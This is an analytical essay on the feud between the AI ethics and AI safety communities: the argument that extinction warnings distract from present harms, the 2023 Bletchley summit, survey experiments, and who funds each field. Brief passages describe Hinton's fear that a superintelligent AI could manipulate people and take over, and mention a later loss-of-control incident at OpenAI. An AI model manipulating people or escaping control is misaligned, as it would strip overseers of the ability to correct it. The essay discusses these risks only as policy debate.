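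They do accept that a real disagreement lies behind the dispute. People close to the Alignment stereotype think developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while people close to the Ethics stereotype think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, money and good faith follow from that. The two groups also tend to have different values, with the Alignment side counting the interests of as many people as possible, including future people, and the Ethics side putting the worst off first.

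Bristow and his co-authors fear that if everybody's opinions line up with one of two groups, as they often do in party politics, the conflict will get worse and governments will do nothing. They give five pieces of advice:

- Give different concerns to different teams within one institution, as in a plan for governing AI by Danielle Allen and others.
- Work together across disciplines, for example on joint policy recommendations.
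- Test disputed claims empirically where possible.
- Be a "surprising validator", someone who says openly when the other side is right.
- Where appropriate, let the public take part in decisions, for instance through citizens' assemblies.

The exchange of March 2023 supports them on the people and the policies. Vardi and Winfield signed a letter whose main fear they didn't emphasise or share, and Dori-Hacohen objected to it although she also worried about nuclear war. The best example from their own list of collaborations is a brief AI Now published in April 2023, which argued that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute had already been calling for developers of such systems to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, according to its newsletter (Akhil, 2023).

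The exchange supports Bristow and his co-authors less well on the quarrel itself. Gebru and her co-authors read the institute's proposals, said which ones they agreed with, and rejected the letter anyway, because they thought that describing AI as a powerful mind did harm whatever policy it was used to support. They had not been misled by a stereotype about what the institute wanted, and more endorsements from unexpected people would not have removed their objection. Bristow and his co-authors also say that only a minority oppose building bridges between the groups, but they cite no survey. They withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't easily check how hostile the two groups were.

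Stix and Maas had advised people to agree on measures and leave the reasons unstated. The institute instead put the most disputed reason in the first sentence of its letter. A letter that asked only for audits, liability and watermarking would have been much harder for the *Stochastic Parrots* authors to reject, though it would probably have attracted far less attention. In October 2023 the institute published a letter closer to this with Encode Justice, a youth organisation. They asked for three specific US policies, and they promised in its subtitle to address "both present harms and emerging threats".

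## The dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, accused the people behind the pause letter of ignoring harms that companies were already causing. Over the next few months other critics went further and argued that warnings about extinction drew attention, money or regulation away from those harms. Crawford had written much the same in 2016. The question mattered more by the summer of 2023, when governments were planning meetings about extinction.

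### What the argument has to show

People usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it contains four claims:

- Attention is scarce, so a minister, newspaper or foundation that spends more time on one danger from AI has less time for the others.
- Warnings about extinction take up a large part of that attention.
- Present harms therefore get less regulation, money or coverage than they otherwise would.
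- AI companies gain, because rules about machines that don't exist yet cost them less than rules about the products they sell.

It is safe to assume that a minister's time is scarce, but less safe to assume that the public's attention is, since a frightening headline may interest people who had never thought about AI. Extinction warnings could also hold back coverage of biased software even if that coverage grew every year, because it might have grown faster without them. The claim about companies is separate. Companies could gain even if present harms got as much attention as before, and attention could shift away from those harms without any company having planned it.

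### Hinton's remark and Whittaker's answer

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 2 May the CNN presenter Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his and that it is easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over (CNN, 2023).

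Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now and by then president of the Signal Foundation, found this "stunning". In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said the people who suffer most from AI now are those whom society already treats badly, and that these harms are existential for them. She also resented the timing. In 2017 she had begun organising Google staff against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones, and she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies. She says Google pushed her out two years later, which the company disputes. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell was also upset that Hinton had not spoken out while at Google, especially after Gebru's dismissal.

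The complaint about Hinton's lack of solidarity is hard to answer. He may have been right that speaking is easier after leaving, but Gebru and Mitchell spoke while they still had jobs to lose. But the complaint doesn't affect whether he was right about AI.

Hinton and Whittaker also used "existential" in different senses. He meant a threat to the existence of humanity, which makes a wrongful arrest less existential than a machine takeover, while she meant a threat to somebody's life or livelihood, so both statements can be true. Their real disagreement was about probability, since a worse outcome deserves more attention only if it has some realistic chance of happening. Whittaker thought a takeover had almost none, because people could still unplug the servers and she saw no evidence that large models were conscious. The danger Hinton described doesn't require consciousness. Her point about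 unplugging is stronger, but Hinton had already told Tapper that a much more intelligent system would be very good at manipulating people.

Whittaker's version of the distraction argument was that talk of superintelligence hid the power of a handful of corporations to decide what these systems do and whom they serve. Hinton's interview with Tapper gives her a little support, because he said technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. But he also wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement, as rival powers have done on nuclear weapons.

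### The extinction statement and the replies of that summer

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Hinton. The statement proposed no specific action, contrary to what Stix and Maas had advised.

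Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and the pollution of information, and that people should pull off the AI bros' masks as in a Scooby-Doo cartoon. That motive is plausible for an executive who was selling the product, but a poor fit for Hinton, who had just given up his job, or for the many academics who signed. Goudarzi asked the executives why they kept releasing and improving a technology that worried them so much.

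Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in mid-May that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. In June, an editorial in *Nature* made the case more fully. It told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today, and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), the editors mainly objected that the doomsday story encouraged nations to race each other, which helps companies attract investment and resist regulation, and that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

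The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar*, answered the editorial with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that principle, the editors needed to show that extinction from AI was extremely improbable, and calling it speculative doesn't do that. Price's principle is a good answer to people who want to stop discussing extinction, but not to those who want to discuss it less, because it doesn't determine how much attention an unlikely disaster should get once people have decided not to ignore it.

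In July, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson gave more specific evidence in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. Lazar is the philosopher who had found the TESCREAL account polemical, and Nelson had led the White House science office. They wrote that major AI companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems.

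Technology companies were cutting all kinds of staff at the time, so the contrast may not mean that they were replacing one kind of work with the other. Safety teams weren't secure either. OpenAI announced its team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and dissolved it less than a year later. Lazar and Nelson wanted governments to keep addressing advanced AI, but they argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, could limit both current and potential dangers.

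Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had no interest in a joint approach. Scientific American published their essay *AI Causes Real Harm* (Hanna and Bender 2023) on 12 August 2023 and reprinted it the next February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and the traumatic work of labelling toxic text. They argued that companies' research reports, which they considered junk science, "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and are then cited by "AI doomers".

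One of Hanna and Bender's examples was the set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in the summer of 2023, which the two thought hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. This was only partly accurate. The companies promised to test their models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, but they also promised to label AI-generated content and research bias and privacy. Hanna and Bender's other complaint, that the commitments were toothless, was fairer, because nobody could enforce them.

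People worried about extinction mostly replied that the public can think about two things at once. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in the Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger of doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) had claimed in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* that revealing one danger "definitively" draws attention to similar ones, but they gave no evidence. Earlier in the same passage, they wrote that a safe superintelligence might solve every other existential threat, so that work on AI risk "will dominate". A critic could quote this as an admission that extinction warnings draw attention away from other problems.

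### Who had taken the word "safety"

The two groups also disagreed about which of them had taken the word "safety" from the other. AI ethics researchers complained that a word most people understand broadly had come to mean one research programme. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces that programme to cybernetics and transhumanism, and describes a community concerned above all with the technical problem of aligning AI.

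Safety researchers had the opposite complaint, that companies used "safety" to mean stopping chatbots from being rude or biased. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-4, released in March 2023, covered hate speech, bias, privacy and false statements alongside help with weapons and signs that the model might seek power. A company could do well on the first four without learning anything about whether its model might seek power. Some people around Yudkowsky began calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", an ugly name, but one that nobody was likely to apply to a better content filter.

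This complaint is the distraction argument with the roles reversed. In this version, companies gain a reputation for being careful by solving an easier problem while the harder one goes unsolved. It is just as hard to prove, because the engineers who taught chatbots not to use slurs might never have worked on controlling a superintelligence. Safety researchers also helped create the situation. Some of them, including Dario Amodei, had developed the method of training a system on people's ratings, and companies later used it to make chatbots polite.

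Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call the narrow usage of "AI safety" the "Catastrophic Conception" and point out that it appears even in sources that seem to reject it. Wikipedia's article, for example, first defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a definition with no sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others. This would let both groups use the term, but it wouldn't settle which harms a government with a fixed budget should study first. A government could also exploit the broad definition by announcing an "AI safety" programme and funding only one part of it.

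Some people tried to work on the definition together. In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford that brought together AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes its purpose as reducing "present and future harms from advanced AI systems".

### The summit at Bletchley Park

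The Stanford meeting took place two weeks after the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit is a useful test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, because officials had to decide which harms to put on the agenda.

In September the government had limited the summit's scope mainly to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It focused on the risk that people might misuse these models, for instance to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and the risk that developers might lose control of them. Officials acknowledged that misinformation, bias and mass automation were important, but thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. The first day's programme still included a session on risks to society, covering elections, bias and global inequality, alongside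 sessions on misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control.

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a "missed opportunity" and a closed event that gave too much weight to remote existential risks, and objected that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules. They wanted the government to address harms that were already happening, such as people losing their jobs because of an algorithm or being refused a fair loan because of their postcode.

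The US vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech on 1 November while in London for the summit. She said governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals and communities. Like Whittaker, she asked whether harm to one person isn't existential for that person, and gave the example of a man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. A safety researcher might have objected that Harris had stretched the word "existential" to cover everything. Chen (2023), then policy director at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

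On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, which covers various harms from AI.

| Kind of harm | What the governments wrote |
|---|---|
| Bias, unfairness, loss of privacy, violations of human rights | Governments need to address them, and the declaration welcomes work under way in other forums |
| Harm in housing, jobs, health care and justice | AI is already in use in these areas and poses significant risks there |
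| Deceptive content | A source of unforeseen risks |
| Misuse of the most capable models | The governments are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Loss of control over the most capable models | Substantial risks may arise, with potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Human extinction | Not mentioned |

The governments called all of these issues important, but the declaration's plan of work is about frontier AI. The letter was therefore right about the order of priorities. It is less clear that work on present harms lost attention or resources. Swoboda and colleagues compare Bletchley to a climate summit, which nobody expects to give equal time to air pollution. Without the worry about frontier models, there would probably have been no summit where bias could have been discussed. The critics reasonably answer that present harms rarely get a summit of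 their own, and that officials who spend months preparing for one on frontier AI can't spend that time on other issues.

Later events also give evidence for both sides. The governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on the risks, and the edition published in January 2025 covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as loss of control. Sunak had launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, but in February 2025 the British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the best example of an institution that grew out of worry about advanced AI and then explicitly set bias aside. Still, ministers justified the change by citing crime and national security, not extinction, and the new US administration was hostile to work on bias.

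France held the next large summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris the same month, with more emphasis on jobs and the public interest. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, complained that it hadn't dealt with advanced AI urgently enough, and he too called it a "missed opportunity".

### Survey experiments on public concern

The best direct evidence is about the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the results.

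The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that they would read alike. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, including bias, misinformation and job losses. In later studies, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

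If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did, giving negative numbers in the table. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses at once.

| What participants judged about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
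|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much they would matter | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much they would matter | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

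Six of the seven differences are positive, including the only one that clearly passes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The headlines worked as intended, because in Studies 1 and 3 people who read about extinction became more inclined to think AI could cause it. Still, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the threshold. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that immediate harms would matter less, as a critic would predict. Study 3 was larger and did not repeat the result. Judging by its unadjusted p-value, its data would be hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. But chance does not easily explain the gap between the two results. Unlike Study 3, Study 2 included Britons and had each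 participant rate one statement of each kind instead of all of them, and either difference might matter. The drop deserves another test before anybody dismisses it.

The distraction argument assumes that attention is limited, but a rating scale doesn't capture that limit, since a participant can give every danger a ten. A ranking comes closer, because moving one danger up moves another down. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the first two studies but used the ratings to test the distraction hypothesis. Participants had also lived through a year of headlines about extinction before they signed up, so even the control group had seen such warnings, and five more headlines may not have changed much.

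None of the participants in the experiments was deciding how to spend a budget or parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis, which concerns individuals, and leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Hoes was similarly careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from the same study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", a stronger conclusion than the study supports.

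*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that extinction takes up much public attention. The study tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which were most likely to mobilise them. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. If most people aren't moved by warnings about extinction, the warnings can't be displacing much of their concern about present harms. A critic can use the same finding to argue that campaigners who talk about extinction are wasting airtime they could have used to talk about jobs and children.

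### Laws, searches and the missing comparison

Legislators and funders matter more to this dispute than survey participants, but the evidence about them is thinner. In 2023 Erich Grunewald looked for signs of distraction in policy, Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he found that governments were still acting on current harms, that search interest in AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady as talk of extinction increased, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive money.

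Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in formal steps. They examine four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, and another is Carina Prunkl, Whittlestone's co-author.

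Their reply on investment is convincing. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for that than warnings about extinction, and it probably explains the warnings too. Their argument about companies is weaker. They argue that companies respond to present harms when their brand is at stake, and cite Google's decision to withdraw Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, but that one case doesn't show how companies usually talk to regulators.

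Those who reject the distraction argument take their evidence on politicians mainly from the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it ignored the dangers of smaller ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if extinction warnings distracted politicians from present harms. In 2025 he signed laws on both kinds of risk, one requiring the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and another on chatbots that act as companions.

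*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although the committee could not rule out catastrophe. So at least some legislators knew about the distraction argument and acted on it. This may mean that the critics were wrong to worry about distraction, or that legislators had listened to them.

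These cases suggest that extinction warnings didn't crowd present harms out of lawmaking altogether. The warnings may still have drawn some attention away, because none of the cases shows what would have happened without them. ChatGPT raised interest in everything to do with AI, so searches for "AI ethics" would probably have risen anyway, and might have risen more without the warnings. A better test would track news coverage or parliamentary debates week by week and check whether discrimination got less attention after events such as the May statement, allowing for the overall growth in AI coverage.

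Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there can be trade-offs. Removing bias and abuse from a training dataset is worth doing if the danger is a biased product, but someone worried about superintelligence might think it useless. A regulator with a small staff has to choose between checking datasets and testing for dangerous capabilities, even if the public cares about both.

Extinction risk and present harms can also lose government attention together, which suggests that they are not simply rivals for it. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, he ended both its provisions on discrimination and its requirement that companies report safety tests of their most powerful models. Two months later, WIRED reported that the government's standards agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it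 wanted from its research partners.

### Whether companies gain

One good piece of evidence supports the claim that companies profit from fear of extinction. In June 2023, three weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to weaken the AI Act. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems should not in themselves count as "high-risk", a label that would have brought strict duties. So a company whose chief executive publicly warned about extinction had privately resisted rules for its existing products. However, the lobbying came before the warnings, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to lobby if nobody had mentioned extinction.

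Other companies made the distraction argument themselves. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who wanted full attention on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the time of the Bletchley summit. Both companies had a commercial reason to play down catastrophic risk, because rules to prevent it would have applied to models like theirs. The argument AI ethics researchers used against the industry was also useful to part of it, but this is no more a reason to reject the argument than Altman's signature is a reason to reject the extinction warning.

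The California bill that Newsom vetoed is a clearer test, because it would have turned the warnings into legal duties. Meta and OpenAI both opposed it, though companies that wanted politicians to concentrate on catastrophe should have welcomed it. Hanna and Bender could reply that companies want to talk about catastrophic risk without being regulated for it, and OpenAI's record fits that fairly well. But then a strict law on catastrophic risk would be one of the better ways to hold the companies to their warnings, and critics of the industry would have a reason to support it.

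Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Companies may well exaggerate what their products can do because it helps sales, but the loss-of-control incident at OpenAI two months later gave outsiders something to check besides the companies' own claims.

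## The dispute over who funds whom

By 2023 the two communities were also criticizing each other's funding. AI ethics researchers said that a few people with technology fortunes had built AI safety as a field and bought it access to government. Safety researchers answered that their field's funding was tiny next to what companies spent on building AI, and that ethics research took money from the companies it studied. These claims are largely true, though the comparison between the two fields' funding depends heavily on what one counts.

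### The fortunes behind AI safety

Gebru had blamed effective altruist money for the direction of AI research in her WIRED essay, and in July 2023 she told a reporter that "the conversation is just hijacked". The article that quoted her, Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), put Open Philanthropy's spending on recruiting and training people to fight rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars. The foundation gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and it began giving priority to existential risk from AI in 2016. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so its older grants can appear under either name.

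*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey on LessWrong, gives yearly figures from Open Philanthropy's public database of grants. It counts only work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and jobs. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to this work in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. Its total since 2017 was about $336 million, roughly 12% of its grants to all causes. Alexander Berger, one of its leaders, reported more than $650 million in grants for 2022 (*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*), most of which had nothing to do with AI.

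The yearly totals fluctuate because the foundation often pays for several years at once. The table lists some of its larger or more disputed grants. The figures for OpenAI and the think tank RAND come from Bordelon (2023), a Politico report titled *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

| Recipient | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | 2017 | $30 million |
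| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
| CSET | Probably January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | $2.9 million |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022 | $5.2 million |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2023 | $4.0 million |
| RAND, on risks from advanced AI | April 2023 | $5.5 million |
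| RAND, on biosecurity | May 2023 | $10 million |

The three CSET grants total $101.9 million, and the foundation records them in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a later Open Philanthropy page and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. CSET reported more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. It is a think tank on national security and emerging technology with more than 50 staff, and some of its researchers emphasise present harms. A critic can fairly count the grants as spending on access to government, since CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to a senior White House post, but it is harder to justify counting them as spending on AI safety research. If the survey's $336 million leaves CSET out, adding the grants gives about $440 million, which may be how the newspaper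 reached "nearly half a billion".

Other people who made fortunes in technology also funded AI safety. Jaan Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave AI safety about $30 million in 2023. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in all those years. That much cryptocurrency is hard to sell at its listed price, and one reader of the LessWrong survey guessed that the institute might get $300 million for it. The same reader doubted that the institute knew how to spend the money. The survey's estimate of the institute's AI safety grants in 2024 is only $5 million.

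The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried's exchange set up in February 2022, closed when FTX went bankrupt that November. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the fund gave AI safety about $32 million up to August. Many recipients of later grants had to return the money, because the bankruptcy process covered payments made from 11 August. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied the safety community while at Princeton, recalled in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that she had asked her co-authors why their work would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The community grew instead. AI safety lost some grants and a good deal of its reputation in the collapse, but Moskovitz and Tallinn were still funding it.

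The safety side was right that its field was small. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. The specialist safety funds gave about $80 million in 2023, when investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI, about 300 times as much. But the comparison with industry doesn't answer the ethics researchers, who thought that AI safety had more money than they did and owed its growth to very few people. In 2024 Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of the $111.2 million in the survey's count. The safety field's small size and reliance on one main donor make it easier for that donor to shape.

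### Company money in ethics research

AI ethics also had awkward funders. When AI Now opened, one of its founders worked for Microsoft and the other for Google. Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's science funding agency, jointly funded a $20 million programme on "fairness in AI". DAIR was founded in 2021 partly to work independently of technology companies, and it started with $3.7 million from foundations.

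The best evidence on company funding came from people who were alarmed by it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's, and takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry campaign to recruit friendly scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, then searched their websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. They recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of these companies, and whether the professor had any financial tie to them at all, such as a student fellowship, past job or internship.

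| Professors | Total | Had won a company grant or award | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 known cases (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with at least one paper on the ethics of AI | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure leaves out the 16 professors whose websites gave too little information. The share would be 65% if none of them had a tie and 98% if all of them did. For grants and awards, the same calculation gives a range of 39% to 71%.

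Abdalla and Abdalla included the professors working on AI because companies might be paying for AI research of every kind. That seems to be what happened with grants, which 58% of professors had received from companies whether or not they had written an ethics paper. The data are good evidence that academic computer science depends on technology companies, but weak evidence that the companies singled out ethicists. The study also counted anyone with one AI ethics paper in just over five years as an ethics researcher, and it covered only computer science departments, so it would have missed the many AI ethics researchers who are lawyers or sociologists.

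Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored two of the first three FAccT conferences, alongside Google. Abdalla and Abdalla also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on the social effects of AI and found 17 articles by researchers. They found that ten of the articles had at least one author with a financial tie to the companies.

It is harder to establish whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Tobacco companies gave more than $130 million to research through their own council, where lawyers rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. We know this because courts forced the companies to release their files. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such files from technology companies and did not claim that the companies meant to corrupt anyone. They argued that researchers who keep asking a company for money will drift towards questions the company likes, such as how to make a product's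 errors mathematically fair. Their argument is plausible, but Gebru worked on both *Gender Shades* and *Stochastic Parrots* while on a company salary.

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted universities to cut most financial ties with the tech industry, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Their reasoning applies at least as well to AI safety. Its researchers also ask the same few donors for money year after year, and some of the best-known researchers work for the companies building the systems. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on AI safety, and a professor who took one would count as company-funded under the method Abdalla and Abdalla used in "The Grey Hoodie Project".

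The NSF funded research on AI safety and AI fairness in similar ways. In 2023 and 2024 it offered $20 million for safety research, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Its fairness programme with Amazon was the same size, and in both cases an outside funder with a strong interest in the subject helped pay for the research.

### One year, counted three ways

Comparing funding for the two fields requires choosing a year and defining each field. The best year to use is 2023, because the figures for safety are fairly good and the foundations supporting ethics made their largest public pledge. On 1 November, the day of Harris's speech in London, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest.

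A narrow definition of safety funding includes only the specialist funders: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, for a total of $80 million. A middle definition adds about $32 million for safety teams inside AI companies and $11 million for universities and the NSF, which brings the total to $123 million. The figure for company teams is a guess, made by multiplying estimated staff numbers by estimated pay, and could be anywhere from $19 million to $54 million. A wide definition also includes the £100 million (about $124 million) that the British government announced for its AI taskforce that April and $20 million in grant programmes that AI companies announced late in the year, for a total of $267 million.

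The narrow definition of ethics funding includes DAIR's starting money and the Amazon programme, and totals $24 million if recipients are assumed to have spent everything in 2023. The middle definition adds a fifth of the foundations' pledge, assuming they would spend it over five years, and totals $64 million. The wide definition includes the whole pledge and totals $224 million.

The table gives the dollars of safety money for each dollar of ethics money.

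| | Ethics, narrow ($24m) | Ethics, middle ($64m) | Ethics, wide ($224m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrow ($80m) | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Safety, middle ($123m) | 5.2 | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| Safety, wide ($267m) | 11 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

People can use real funding announcements to argue either that safety had eleven times as much money as ethics or that ethics had nearly three times as much as safety, depending on which field they want to look richer. These ratios differ by a factor of about 30, which is a good reason to distrust any single ratio in this dispute.

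The wide definitions are the least useful, because they count pledges of several years, whether from foundations or a government, as one year's money. The narrow definition of ethics is too small, because it leaves out AI Now, Data & Society and every law professor whose university pays for the work. The middle definition of safety includes the companies' safety teams, but no definition of ethics here includes their fairness teams. Allowing for these problems, safety probably had something like twice as much funding as ethics in 2023, but I wouldn't put much weight on that estimate.

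The ethics researchers' complaint was better founded before the foundations made their pledge in November 2023. Until then, only the funding in the narrow column existed, and safety leads in every row of that column. Gebru wrote her WIRED essay a year before the pledge.

### Fellows in Congress

Bordelon's report appeared in October 2023, when Congress was considering its first general laws on AI. The Horizon Institute, which Open Philanthropy had helped to start the year before, was paying AI and biotechnology specialists to work as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led the majority leader's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to obtain a licence before developing advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

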